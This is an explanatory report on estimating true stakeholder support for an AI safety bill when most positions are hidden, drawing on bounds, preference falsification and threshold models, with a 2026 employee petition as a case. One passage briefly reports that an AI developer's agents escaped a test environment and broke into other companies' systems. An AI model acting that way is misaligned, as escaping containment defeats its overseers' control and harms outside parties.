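# Estimating real stakeholder support for an AI safety measure when most positions are hidden

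## What counts as support, and what a visible count can tell

Support for an AI safety measure is the share of some group that wants it to pass. A measure here is a rule, law or commitment with specific wording, such as a bill requiring outside audits of companies' most capable AI systems. Its stakeholders are the people and organisations that it affects or that can affect whether it passes. Most of them never say where they stand, and some who speak say something other than what they think. Anyone estimating true support has to infer hidden opinions from visible evidence: signatures, endorsements, votes, lobbying filings, survey answers and reports from insiders. Most of the methods come from political scientists and statisticians, who have long faced the same problem with legislatures and with surveys that many people decline to answer.

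The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, can serve as the example. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. It would require the largest developers of "frontier" models, the most capable AI systems, to publish safety frameworks, undergo independent audits and report serious incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce. It would also bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers in the same areas, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Much of the opposition is to this overriding of state law, which lawyers call pre-emption.

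Within a week, Lori Trahan's office published a release, *What They're Saying*, which said a "broad coalition of stakeholders" was praising the bill and quoted people at nine organisations. All nine are think tanks, research institutes or campaign groups, and none is a developer or a trade association.

### Support among whom?

The June discussion draft that became the bill covered developers that had trained a frontier model and had at least $500 million in annual revenue. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI among them. In a group of five, one company changing its mind moves the support rate by 20 percentage points. Their employees are a different and far larger group. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told lawmakers in September that the company supported the bill's audit requirement,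 CBS News reported in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. That is the position of one company, and it doesn't show what share of OpenAI's staff agree.

A trade association speaks for many firms, so an analyst has to decide whether to count it once or once per member. A developer that belongs to one can also be counted twice, once for its own position and once through the association.

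Support among legislators looks easier to measure because the House has a fixed number of seats. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists six sponsors, a referral to two committees and no vote. Six of 435 members is 1.4%, but the whole House may be the wrong group to measure against. The bill first needs support from the Energy and Commerce Committee. If it fails this year, a successor will face different members, because Democrats will hold at least a 259–173 margin in the House after the November elections, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

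Nobody keeps a register of organisations with a stake in AI law, so there is no denominator for turning "nine organisations" into a share of campaign groups.

The public is a defined population that pollsters can sample, but they have mostly asked about things other than the bill. Hendrix cites an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey in which 65% of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward* reports a campaign group's polls in the two sponsors' districts, where 56% of Obernolte's constituents and 63% of Trahan's opposed efforts to "weaken" state AI laws. Few people tell a pollster that they want a law on catastrophic risk weakened. The Annenberg result could be read as support for the bill and the district polls as opposition, but neither measures support for the bill as a whole.

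Five companies, 435 legislators and an unknown number of charities do not form a single population, so adding them together makes no sense. A figure for "stakeholder support" is meaningless without a named group.

### Five things that pass for support

A stakeholder's private preference is what it would choose if nobody could see or punish the choice. Its public position is what it says, signs or votes in the open. The support rate is the share of a defined group whose private preference favours the measure, so public positions are only evidence of that rate.

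Even reading a public position takes judgement. TechNet, a network of technology executives, responded to the FRONTIER Act by saying it welcomed "the continued evolution of the conversation" and looked forward to working with the sponsors. This commits TechNet to nothing and should be recorded as silent, though a hurried reader would record it as support. Politicians also mistake vague statements for support when it suits them. In a November 2025 letter opposing federal pre-emption, Matsui (2025), a Democratic member of the House, wrote that leading AI companies agreed with the direction of SB 53, California's transparency law for large developers. She cited Anthropic's endorsement of the law and OpenAI's statement that it was "pleased to see" in it a path towards harmonisation with the federal government. Unlike Anthropic's endorsement, OpenAI's statement is compatible with wanting a federal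 law to replace SB 53 altogether.

Much support is conditional. Of the nine organisations on Trahan's list, four mention flaws or remaining issues in the quotations her office chose. A fifth, the non-profit Fathom, appears there without reservations, but in its release on the day the bill was introduced, Fathom (2026) asked for a "priority improvement" that would let the government make companies close gaps in their safeguards before a catastrophe is imminent. One of the bill's sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, called it "not perfect" in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), the announcement from Obernolte's office.

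Not every critic of a bill makes their support conditional on changes, though. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI listed flaws but still called the bill the best of its kind in any jurisdiction, so he plainly prefers it to no law. Broadband Breakfast reports that Ted Lieu, a California Democrat about to join his party's House leadership, would reject a bill that sets federal standards as a ceiling on what states may require. That makes him an opponent of the text as introduced, and possibly a supporter of an amended text. The two men differ on whether they would take this wording over no law at all, and an endorsement seldom makes that clear.

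Companies can also make their support conditional on the rule binding their rivals. A developer may rank "everyone submits to audits" above "nobody does", and "nobody does" above "we alone do". Such a company can consistently support a law while declining to act alone. House Speaker Mike Johnson did not address this possibility in September when he said, after the heads of several AI companies had called for slower development, "If they want to slow it down, they should" (WYSO, *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*). A developer that keeps its pace after such a call may be insincere or may be waiting for a rule that covers its competitors, and its conduct alone does not show which.

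Intensity is how strongly a stakeholder feels about an issue, and salience is how much they care about it compared with other issues. A measure that 60% of stakeholders mildly support can lose to determined opposition from 10%. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The poll is good evidence that the subject as a whole matters to voters, but weak evidence about audits of frontier models, because the question combined AI with data centres, and voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres in the same election.

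Finally, a headcount leaves out who has the power to decide. In Utah, a bill with similar aims, HB 286, cleared a House committee without a dissenting vote. The White House then wrote to the state Senate's majority leader calling the bill "unfixable", and it died in the Senate, as Broadband Breakfast recounts in *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Any federal measure needs the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto, and Donald Trump suggested in September that he would not sign a bill setting new rules for AI, according to Reuters in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). A measure can therefore have a high support rate and still be unlikely to pass.

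### A principle is not a text

Almost everyone in this debate supports AI oversight. On 1 December 2026, a Utah Republican, the head of a technology trade association and a privacy advocate spoke on a panel in Washington. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that all three wanted more oversight but disagreed over whether federal law should override the states. A count of their support would therefore be unanimous for the principle of oversight but split on a preemption clause.

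Support for one part of a bill does not imply support for the whole bill either. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that both the large developers and the safety advocates already supported disclosure and third-party auditing. He may well be right, but it would not follow that either group supports the FRONTIER Act, because the Act combines audits with pre-emption, and the two groups want opposite things from pre-emption.

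The wording also changes between versions. The June draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Two trade associations, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported it, while Public Citizen, Public Knowledge and the union federation AFL-CIO criticised the pre-emption. The July bill narrowed that clause. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a further version that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes this rewrite as a setback for the industry's push for a single national standard, so the associations' support in June does not show whether they support the November version. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that even Obernolte, the lead sponsor of the July text, had not signed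 on to Trahan's changes.

A count can badly misstate a group's position, as the example of Encode AI, a campaign group, shows. Its general counsel appears on Trahan's July list calling the bill "very much a step in the right direction". In September Encode AI signed a letter to Senate leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), that set out minimum requirements for a federal framework. One was that states keep the right to go beyond federal rules. The FRONTIER Act as introduced fails that requirement in the areas it covers. An analyst who entered Encode AI as "for H.R. 9925" in July would have recorded approval of the bill's general direction as support for its text.

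### What the visible count allows

Suppose an analyst has fixed the group and the wording, and sorted every stakeholder as openly for, openly against or silent. How much can the analyst infer about the support rate?

Write *a* for the share openly for, *b* for the share openly against, and *s* = 1 − *a* − *b* for the share who are silent. Let *q* be the proportion of the silent who privately favour the measure. If the open positions are sincere, the support rate is

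*a* + *s* × *q*.

Nobody has observed *q*, but it must be between 0 and 1. The true support rate is therefore at least *a* (if *q* = 0) and at most *a* + *s* (if *q* = 1), which equals 1 − *b*. Silent stakeholders who have no opinion count as not in favour, which doesn't change the formula.

If 30 of 100 stakeholders are openly for a measure, 10 are openly against it and 60 are silent, the support rate is between 30% and 90%. A campaigner would probably quote 75%, because 30 of the 40 who spoke are in favour. If a quarter of the silent stakeholders are in favour, that adds 15 supporters and the true rate is 45%, a minority. A majority requires at least 21 of the 60 silent stakeholders to be in favour, and the visible count cannot show whether they are.

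The economist Charles Manski gave this way of reasoning its modern form. Horowitz and Manski (1995) showed that an analyst can bound a population figure even when some survey answers are missing, but that a single number requires, except in special cases, untestable assumptions about the missing people. Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, developed the approach into a general theory. "Partial identification" means that the data narrow the answer only to a range. This range differs from a margin of error, which shrinks as a pollster interviews more people. In the example, the analyst has already looked at all 100 stakeholders, and the bounds are still 60 points apart. They move closer together only when silent stakeholders reveal their views or the analyst adds an assumption. The lecture notes *Partial Identification* make the same point with houses that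 never came onto the market. At one extreme all of them would have sold and at the other none would, so the width of the range equals the share of houses missing from the data.

When most people are silent, a wide range is the correct report, and a narrower one would get its precision from the analyst's assumptions. Still, the survey statistician William Cochran considered intervals of this type in the 1950s and dropped them because they were often too wide to be useful. His objection applies to the FRONTIER Act. With six sponsors and no vote, the bounds on support in the House run from 1.4% to nearly 100%, and if 100 members declared against the bill, the upper bound would fall only to 77%. But bounds can sometimes establish a majority, as they would if 55 of the 100 stakeholders had come out in favour, whatever the other 45 thought.

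### Why people are silent matters more than how many

Most people get from the bounds to a single figure by assuming, without noticing, that the silent organisations resemble those that spoke. This holds when the decision to speak has nothing to do with the opinion, and statisticians then call the silence ignorable. An organisation may be silent because it has no press officer or has not read the bill. If all 60 silent organisations have reasons like these, about 45 of them are in favour and 75% is a fair estimate.

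Silence is nonignorable when its likelihood depends on the hidden preference. A company that dislikes an audit rule may keep quiet because opposing safety looks bad after a summer of AI incidents, in which case the silent are less favourable than those who spoke. An employee who wants the rule more than the employer does may also keep quiet, which makes the silent more favourable. Both kinds of silence can occur in the same industry, and they bias the estimate in opposite directions.

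The table shows what each possibility implies for the example. Every row has the same visible count of 30 for, 10 against and 60 silent.

| Silent stakeholders in favour | True support rate | Share of supporters who spoke | Share of the rest who spoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 60 | 30% | 100% | 14% |
| 15 of 60 | 45% | 67% | 18% |
| 20 of 60 | 50% | 60% | 20% |
| 45 of 60 | 75% | 40% | 40% |
| 60 of 60 | 90% | 33% | 100% |

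The two camps speak at the same rate only in the fourth row, so the silence is ignorable only there. If the true rate is 45%, supporters are nearly four times as likely to speak as everyone else, which is plausible for a measure with "safety" in its description. An analyst cannot tell which row is correct from the 40 visible positions alone and needs other evidence, such as confidential surveys or statistical models of who stays silent.

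A weaker assumption can still narrow the bounds. If the analyst assumes that silent stakeholders are no more favourable than those who spoke, then *q* is at most 75%, and the bounds tighten from 30–90% to 30–75%. The assumption is explicit, so others can challenge it, and they probably should when the silent stakeholders are employees who fear their managers.

Some people openly endorse what they privately oppose, or oppose what they privately want. Political scientists call this preference falsification, and the estimates so far have ignored it. Suppose that up to 6 of the 30 open supporters and up to 2 of the 10 open opponents are misstating their preferences. The lower bound drops to 24% and the upper bound rises to 92%. In general, if at most a share *m* of the whole group are false supporters and at most a share *n* are false opponents, the support rate lies between *a* − *m* and 1 −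 *b* + *n*. If any number of the open positions could be false, the range is 0 to 100%, and the count does nothing to narrow it.

Nicoletti, Peracchi and Foliano (2011) faced a problem with the same structure when estimating poverty rates for ten European countries from a household survey in which some people did not respond and others misreported their incomes. They set an upper limit on the probability of misclassifying someone as poor or not poor, and derived bounds that allowed for both faults. Estimating support from a count of endorsements requires a similar limit on how many are insincere. In the case of 55 open supporters out of 100, where a majority looked certain, even five false endorsements would bring the lower bound down to exactly half.

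## Why stakeholders conceal what they think

How many endorsements are insincere, and which way silent stakeholders lean, depends on what people stand to gain or lose by speaking. The best-known theory of this comes from the economist Timur Kuran, who wanted to explain why revolutions surprise almost everyone. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah of Iran went into exile, the CIA concluded that his position was very secure. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, the revolution's leader, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive the protests. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) argued that both misjudged the Shah's position because Iranians who wanted change hid this for as long as the opposition looked weak.

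### What a person weighs before speaking

In Kuran's model each person has a private preference *x* and chooses a public position *y*. The value to them of stating *y* is

*V*(*y*) = *R*(*y*) + *N*(*y* | *x*).

*R* is reputation, the rewards and punishments that other people hand out. It favours a side more strongly as more people openly take it. *N* is integrity, which shrinks as the stated position moves away from the private one.

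The formula omits how much the person wants the measure to pass, because Kuran assumed that one voice has almost no effect on the outcome. He later called the outcome, reputation and integrity terms intrinsic, reputational and expressive utility. Omitting intrinsic utility makes sense for one employee among thousands, but less so for a company when a bill covers only five developers, since one company's declaration might decide whether the bill passes.

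Suppose an employee privately favours an audit rule that her company opposes. She can openly back the rule or repeat the company's line, and either choice earns her up to 10 points of reputation, in proportion to the share of her colleagues who do the same. She dislikes lying, so misstating her view takes away 4 points. If a share *S* of her colleagues openly back the rule and the rest repeat the company's line, backing it is worth 10*S* to her and repeating the company's line is worth 10(1 − *S*) − 4. She therefore backs the rule openly once *S* passes 30%. A colleague who holds the same opinion but dislikes lying more, and so loses 8 points by it, backs the rule openly once *S* passes 10%.

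Since each person's choice depends on everyone else's, the same private opinions can produce very different public outcomes. In one of Kuran's examples, nobody openly backs the opposition as long as people expect its share of public support to stay below 20%. If they come to expect more than 20%, they switch sides one after another until everyone openly backs the opposition, even though no one's private preferences have changed.

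Kuran also concluded that a shift in private opinion can make a collapse like this possible but cannot start one. In another of his examples, 20% of people want change as strongly as the model permits, yet none of them speaks. This result depends on his assumption that even the most committed people stay silent when they expect no one else to speak. If a few people are willing to speak alone, a change in private opinion can be enough to start a collapse.

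### How one person can change the count

A decade before Kuran, the sociologist Mark Granovetter worked out how sensitive such chain reactions are to the exact mix of people. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) defines a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does. Its main example is a riot, but it also applies the idea to strikes and voting, and the idea fits an open letter equally well.

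If 100 employees have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the employee with threshold 0 signs without waiting for anyone. That signature is enough for the employee with threshold 1, two signatures are enough for the next, and eventually all 100 sign. If the second employee's threshold is 2 instead of 1, the first employee still signs, but nobody else will act on a single signature. The count then stops at one, although the average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51.

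An outsider would conclude that the first workforce is in revolt and that the second is content apart from one eccentric. Granovetter imagined newspapers making the same mistake about his two crowds. Counting the people who act can even rank groups in the wrong order. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) describes a group in which everyone has a threshold of 1. Its members are far more willing to act than the average member of the 0-to-99 group, yet none of them acts, because nobody will go first.

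Chance alone can produce the gap. Granovetter considered groups of 100 drawn at random from a large population whose thresholds run evenly from 0% to 99%. In 37% of draws, the group contains nobody willing to start. In another 14%, it contains one starter but nobody with a threshold of 1%, so about half of the groups end with at most one participant. Two AI companies could hire from the same pool, and employees at only one of them might produce a mass letter.

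Real people don't follow their thresholds this strictly, which makes the outcome less fragile. Macy and Evtushenko replaced the fixed threshold with a probability, so that a simulated person sometimes joined slightly early or failed to join on time. A little randomness removed most of the unpredictability, because someone usually filled the gap by happening to join early. The 0-to-99 case therefore shows that a tiny difference can matter, but it is a poor guide to how often it does. Macy and Evtushenko still agree with Granovetter that participation can stall at a level that doesn't reflect what members want.

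People can also take part in something they don't privately support. Granovetter cites interviews with delinquent boys, most of whom did not think crime was right and had little desire to commit it. They joined in because they would have lost status by refusing. Similarly, 100 people can sign a letter without all of them privately supporting it. Fear of colleagues can lower the threshold at which someone acts as easily as fear of a manager can raise it.

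### The spiral of silence

Fear of disapproval can silence people even when nobody has the power to punish them. People watch what others seem to think because they fear isolation, and those who believe they are in the minority speak less. Their side then looks smaller than it is, which silences more of them. The German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann called this process a spiral of silence.

Matthes, Knoll and von Sikorski pooled 66 studies with more than 27,000 participants to measure the first step, the link between believing that others agree and speaking out. *The “Spiral of Silence” Revisited* (2018) reports a correlation of 0.10. In a group where half speak and half feel outnumbered, this means that 55% of those who feel supported speak, compared with 45% of those who feel outnumbered. The correlation was no weaker online. It was largest, at 0.34, when people talked to family, friends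 or neighbours about issues they meet in their own lives.

These figures give a rough idea of how much social pressure can distort a count. In the example with 30 of 100 stakeholders openly for a measure and 10 openly against, the naive estimate of support is 75%. Suppose every supporter feels backed by the majority and everyone else feels outnumbered. With a correlation of 0.10, supporters would speak about 1.2 times as often as the rest, and true support would be about 71%. With a correlation of 0.34, they would speak twice as often, and true support would be about 60%. Supporters would have to speak more than three times as often for the apparent majority to be a minority, so a spiral of silence of the usual size couldn't cause that alone.

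Employees of AI companies could be a harder case. When they discuss their own work with close colleagues, they are more like the people in the 0.34 group than like the average participant, although that group's listeners did not include colleagues. They may also lose a job or a promotion for speaking, a heavier penalty than a neighbour's disapproval.

### Private agreement is not common knowledge

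Suppose three engineers each want an outside audit, but each will sign a letter only if the other two sign. A researcher surveys them confidentially and tells each one separately that the other two also want an audit. They still may not sign, because the first engineer doesn't know whether the second has heard the result. If the second hasn't, she will expect to be alone and won't sign, so the first holds back.

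If the researcher instead reads the result aloud to all three engineers together, each knows that the others agree, knows that the others know it, and so on. Philosophers and economists call this common knowledge. The engineers' opinions are the same in both cases, but now each can rely on the others to act.

Sometimes people conceal a position because they don't know how many others share it. Granovetter describes villagers who have adopted family planning but keep it to themselves because they think few others have. Enough villagers may have adopted it that the rest would too if they knew. This is a form of pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group misjudge what most members think or do.

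A public event can therefore sharply increase the number of open supporters without persuading anyone. A resignation letter can do this even after many private conversations have failed to, if everyone reads it and knows that everyone else has read it.

### Which way each motive biases the count

The direction of the bias depends on whom people fear, or on what they hope to avoid.

| Motive for silence | What it tends to hide | Effect on an estimate taken from open positions |
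|---|---|---|
| Fear of an employer that opposes the measure | Support | Too low |
| Fear of a public that wants the measure | Opposition | Too high |
| Avoiding blame for the outcome | Both | Either way |
| Free riding on others' efforts | Both | Too low for the side with many members and small stakes |

The first row needs care because not all employers oppose safety rules. OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act's audit requirement, so an employee there who thinks the audits would be useless has a reason to keep quiet. In that case, fear of the employer would hide opposition. An analyst should look up the employer's position before deciding whether its staff's silence hides support or opposition.

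Fear of the public applies most clearly to companies and politicians, who can praise safety in general and let the bill die in committee.

Some stakeholders conceal their position because they may be blamed whichever side they take. A legislator can be blamed for backing a strict rule if an AI company then moves its investment elsewhere, or for opposing the rule if an accident follows. Saying nothing protects against both charges, so such a legislator's silence is weak evidence of either support or opposition.

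Free riding means benefiting from something while leaving the effort and risk of securing it to others. If, as Kuran assumes, a single voice hardly matters, an employee has little reason to risk a career for a rule that will pass or fail regardless. A company facing a large compliance bill has more reason to speak than any one of 10,000 employees who would each be slightly safer. If both sides have equal support, the side with the concentrated stake will probably appear to have more.

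### The September 2026 resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, publicly resigned and wrote that his employer and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". A New York Times report carried by The Irish Times, which drew on a dozen employees of AI companies, described the reaction. One Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying," and another wrote that Coxon had taken "the group chat public". Within days, Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, called for companies to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he worried AI would "kill us all". Some employees urged their executives to pause development.

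On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower improvement of AI models. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly agreed, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed the effort.

Much of this seems to fit Kuran's theory. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a non-profit that lobbies for regulation, said that people had long been afraid of seeming "too alarmist, too extreme" and that there was now "a bit of a dam break". The chat messages suggest that Coxon told his colleagues little that was new to them.

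But there is good evidence that opinions had changed. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into other companies' systems. Nine people told the Times that employees at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind then met to discuss what to do, and that many agreed AI was being built too fast. Roy Bahat, who runs the investment firm Bloomberg Beta, said that sober researchers who had prided themselves on being even-handed were "now sounding terrified". Coxon said that incidents such as the July hack had increased his concern, and called his decision the end of a gradual process.

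These views were not secret before he resigned, either. By then more than 1,200 employees had signed the Pacing the Frontier petition for a way to slow AI development internationally. Anthropic had called for a coordinated pause mechanism on 4 June, and Altman had told reporters of a "need to pace" development as models became more capable, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Altman had written as early as 2023 that AI could do grievous harm. The executives' September statements therefore revealed little they had been hiding, but they made agreement among rivals more visible.

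Granovetter borrowed from the sociologist Max Weber the example of people who all open umbrellas when a shower begins, who look coordinated but are reacting to the rain. If AI researchers had likewise been reacting only to the July incident, their statements would probably have come soon after it, as the petition did. Steele and Kirsch made theirs seven weeks later, in the same week as the resignation. This suggests that Coxon influenced when they spoke, whatever had formed their opinions.

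The most likely explanation is that the summer's incidents changed some minds and the resignation made it easier to speak, but we don't know how much each contributed. A dozen people willing to talk to a reporter are a poor sample of the staff of several companies, and "we've all" refers to the members of a group chat, who probably joined because they were worried.

The executives' statements also changed employees' incentives. Before 12 September, an Anthropic employee who called for a slowdown might have feared contradicting the company. After that date, the employee would be agreeing with the chief executive, and a colleague who thought the alarm overblown had more reason to keep quiet. Employee statements are therefore weaker evidence of private support if they were made after 12 September. Some sceptics still spoke up, and on 16 September Associated Press' *Divisions emerge in the tech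 industry* (2026) reported disagreement over a coordinated slowdown.

### Telling revealed opinion from changed opinion

The best evidence would be anonymous surveys of the same employees at several dates, compared with a count of public statements. If 60% of a company's staff anonymously favoured a slowdown in June, August and late September, while the share saying so publicly rose from 5% to 20%, more employees would be revealing opinions they already held. If anonymous support had instead risen from 30% in June to 60% in August, the incidents would more likely be the cause. A rise only after 8 September would suggest a third explanation, that Coxon's arguments had persuaded people.

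*Observing the „spiral“ in the spiral of silence* (Matthes) surveyed people about unemployment in three waves and related changes in the opinion climate to changes in how much they expressed their views. An AI company could survey its staff in the same way, if they trusted that their answers were anonymous.

Without surveys, dated private records are the next best source. Kuran praises Alexis de Tocqueville's history of the French Revolution for relying almost entirely on documents from before 1789, such as minutes of assemblies and confidential government files. Here the equivalents would be chat messages and internal memos written before 21 July. They would still overrepresent people who write about AI risk at work, but hindsight could not have altered them.

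Memories collected afterwards are much less reliable. Kuran notes that people who join a winning side tend to date their support earlier than it began, and that after elections more people claim to have voted for the winner than actually did. An employee who says in October that they have wanted a slowdown since spring may be right, but someone who changed their mind in August could easily remember it the same way.

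### The problem with explaining it afterwards

Preference falsification is hard to show before people reveal their views, though easy to claim afterwards. A believer in the theory can say that a silent group is hiding its support and, if the group later speaks, that the hidden support has come out. Because the theory fits both outcomes, an analyst can't use it to work out how many of the 60 silent stakeholders favour a measure today.

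Kuran anticipated part of this problem. He argued that historians make revolutions look inevitable because in hindsight they notice the evidence that fits, and he accepted that data on hidden preferences were scarce. His account also gives a reason to distrust campaigners who say they have a silent majority. He wrote that opposition leaders try to spread the belief that almost everyone privately wants change, and that they can do so without knowing the real numbers. If enough people believe them, the claim may produce the public support it was supposed to describe.

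*When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019) used a computer simulation to test whether Kuran's model can account for political cascades that are possible but rare. A simulation can show that the mechanism works under stated assumptions, but not that it was operating at Anthropic in September.

Thresholds are no easier to observe in advance. One can infer them from the order in which people acted, but Granovetter calls this tautological, because it uses the outcome to explain itself. A better test is to estimate thresholds in one place and use them to predict behaviour in another. He reports that David Dozier did this with the adoption of family planning in 23 Korean villages, using 18 to estimate the model and five to test it. The predictions were far better than those of standard methods when background characteristics explained more than half of the variation in thresholds, and worse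 when they explained less. Even the good results need caution, because researchers could not have measured some of those characteristics before the events they were predicting.

A claim of hidden support deserves more weight if someone makes it in advance and puts a number on it. The claim that "most AI researchers secretly want this bill" is nearly impossible to refute, but the prediction that "an anonymous poll of this company will find at least twice the support that its public signatures show" could turn out to be false within a month.

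## Open letters and lists of endorsers

An open letter records only the people who agree with it. People who disagree, are undecided or never heard of the letter are all missing from the list, so readers can't tell them apart. The July 2026 petition from employees of AI companies, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), is a good example to study because its text is short, its list of signers is public, and several people counted the signatures as they came in.

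### What the signers asked for

The petition's only request is that the US government support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research that produces their successors. Its signers argue that companies may be close to automating development in this way, that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to control the results, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

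The signers did not ask anyone to pause or slow down now. They also did not endorse a bill, describe the tools or say what should trigger their use. Encode AI helped organise the petition with another non-profit, Guidelight AI Standards, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Encode AI is also on Trahan's list of groups praising the FRONTIER Act, but the petition doesn't mention the Act, and an analyst can infer almost nothing from a signature about the signer's view of audits or pre-emption.

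Some coverage overstated the petition's request. Gold wrote in CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that staff had urged the government to slow the pace of AI development. Ted Lieu linked the petition to his proposed "kill switch" bill, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Anyone counting from the headlines would record more than 1,000 people as supporting a slowdown, which the petition doesn't request.

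The signers' comments show how widely they disagree. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) is a GitHub user's copy of the list and its 70 public comments, saved on 28 July. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon want an international slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a planned attempt to a panicked one. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his signature "a bit of a conflicted endorsement".

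Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of the signers and said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). His claim is too sweeping, since David Clyde of OpenAI wrote that he feared every path he could see without a negotiated slowdown in the near future.

The endorsers all support the request as worded. But if the measure under study is an immediate slowdown, they include supporters, opponents and people who haven't decided.

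### How the list grew, and who checked it

The Next Web counted 1,134 signers at the launch on 28 July. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* reported 1,293 by the morning of 30 July, and Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) reported 1,324 by 2 August.

About 86% of the August signatures were therefore in place on the first day. The organisers must have collected most of them before going public, so the launch count largely reflects how many willing people they reached in private. Over the next few days, the petition was in the news and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, yet only 190 more people signed. A bigger increase would have been likely if thousands of supporters had not signed only because they hadn't heard of the petition or feared that their employer would object. Still, the small increase doesn't prove that support is low.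 Supporters may have seen little point in becoming the 1,200th name, and the organisers may have needed time to process new signatures.

Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to "deliberately pace" development* (2026) calls the signers "verified" but doesn't explain who checked them or how. Of the 1,134 signers in akrolsmir's copy, 867 gave a name, and colleagues could spot a false one. For the other 267, readers see only an employer's name and must trust the organisers. An OpenAI employee known online as Roon reported signing with a real name, which the organisers replaced because they thought the pseudonym was "cooler", so they knew more about at least one signer than they printed.

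False signatures are a minor worry here. Even if every anonymous signature were fake, the count would fall by about a quarter. The uncertainty about how many supporters never signed is many times larger.

### What share of the staff signed

The total of 1,134 signers doesn't show what share of employees signed. On the evening of 28 July, the AI researcher Andrew Trask estimated that share by comparing the number of signers at each company with its headcount on LinkedIn. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces his tally.

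| Company | Share who signed | Signers | LinkedIn headcount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |
| All three | 4.2% | 1,095 | 26,259 |

The LinkedIn headcounts are unreliable. They include some people who have left the company but still list it as their employer, and they miss staff who have no profile. They also combine researchers with recruiters and sales staff, some of whom signed, so an analyst interested in researchers' opinions needs a separate count of researchers.

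The signer counts also have faults. Trask searched the petition's web page for each company's name, which counts people twice if their entry repeats the name, as at least three Google entries do. More seriously, the Google signers come from all over the company, including a security chief at Google Cloud, but the headcount of 10,219 is far too small to be Google's whole staff. The Google row therefore counts signers who aren't included in its headcount, so the true share at DeepMind is probably lower than 1.9%.

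Even so, Anthropic's staff almost certainly signed at a higher rate than OpenAI's or Google DeepMind's, since errors in the headcounts are unlikely to explain the gap. For OpenAI's share to match Anthropic's, OpenAI would have to employ about 3,600 people, a third of the LinkedIn figure. Google DeepMind would have to employ about 2,000.

A company's higher signing rate doesn't mean its employees agree at a higher rate. Anthropic's chief executive and several of its co-founders signed, so employees there who added their names were siding with their leadership. Recruitment may also have differed between companies. The blogger thinks the organisers concentrated on senior staff, and people who have signed tend to ask colleagues they know, so a company with many early signers can widen its lead. Someone who works on automating AI research is also more likely to hear about such a petition than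 someone who sells advertising software.

Suppose 40% of the staff at each company privately favour the request. The table would look as it does if about 25% of those supporters signed at Anthropic, 8% at OpenAI and 5% at Google DeepMind. A fivefold difference in signing rates is large but quite possible given differences in leadership and recruitment. Readers therefore cannot use the tally to rank the three companies by how much their staff support the petition.

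### From signers to supporters

The chance that a supporter signs is the signing probability, *p*. If nobody signs without agreeing, the share of staff who signed equals the support rate multiplied by *p*, and so

support rate = 4.2% / *p*.

If one supporter in ten signed, 42% of the staff at the three companies support the request. If one in two signed, only 8.4% do. A majority supports it only if the signing probability, *p*, is below 8.4%, or about one in 12. The signing probability cannot be lower than 4.2%, because support would then exceed 100%.

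Whenever people argue about a petition, they assume a value for *p*, the share of supporters who sign, that does not come from the list of signatures. A campaigner who claims that each signature stands for many silent colleagues is assuming that *p* is small, while a sceptic who treats the 96% of staff who did not sign as disagreeing is assuming that it is close to 1.

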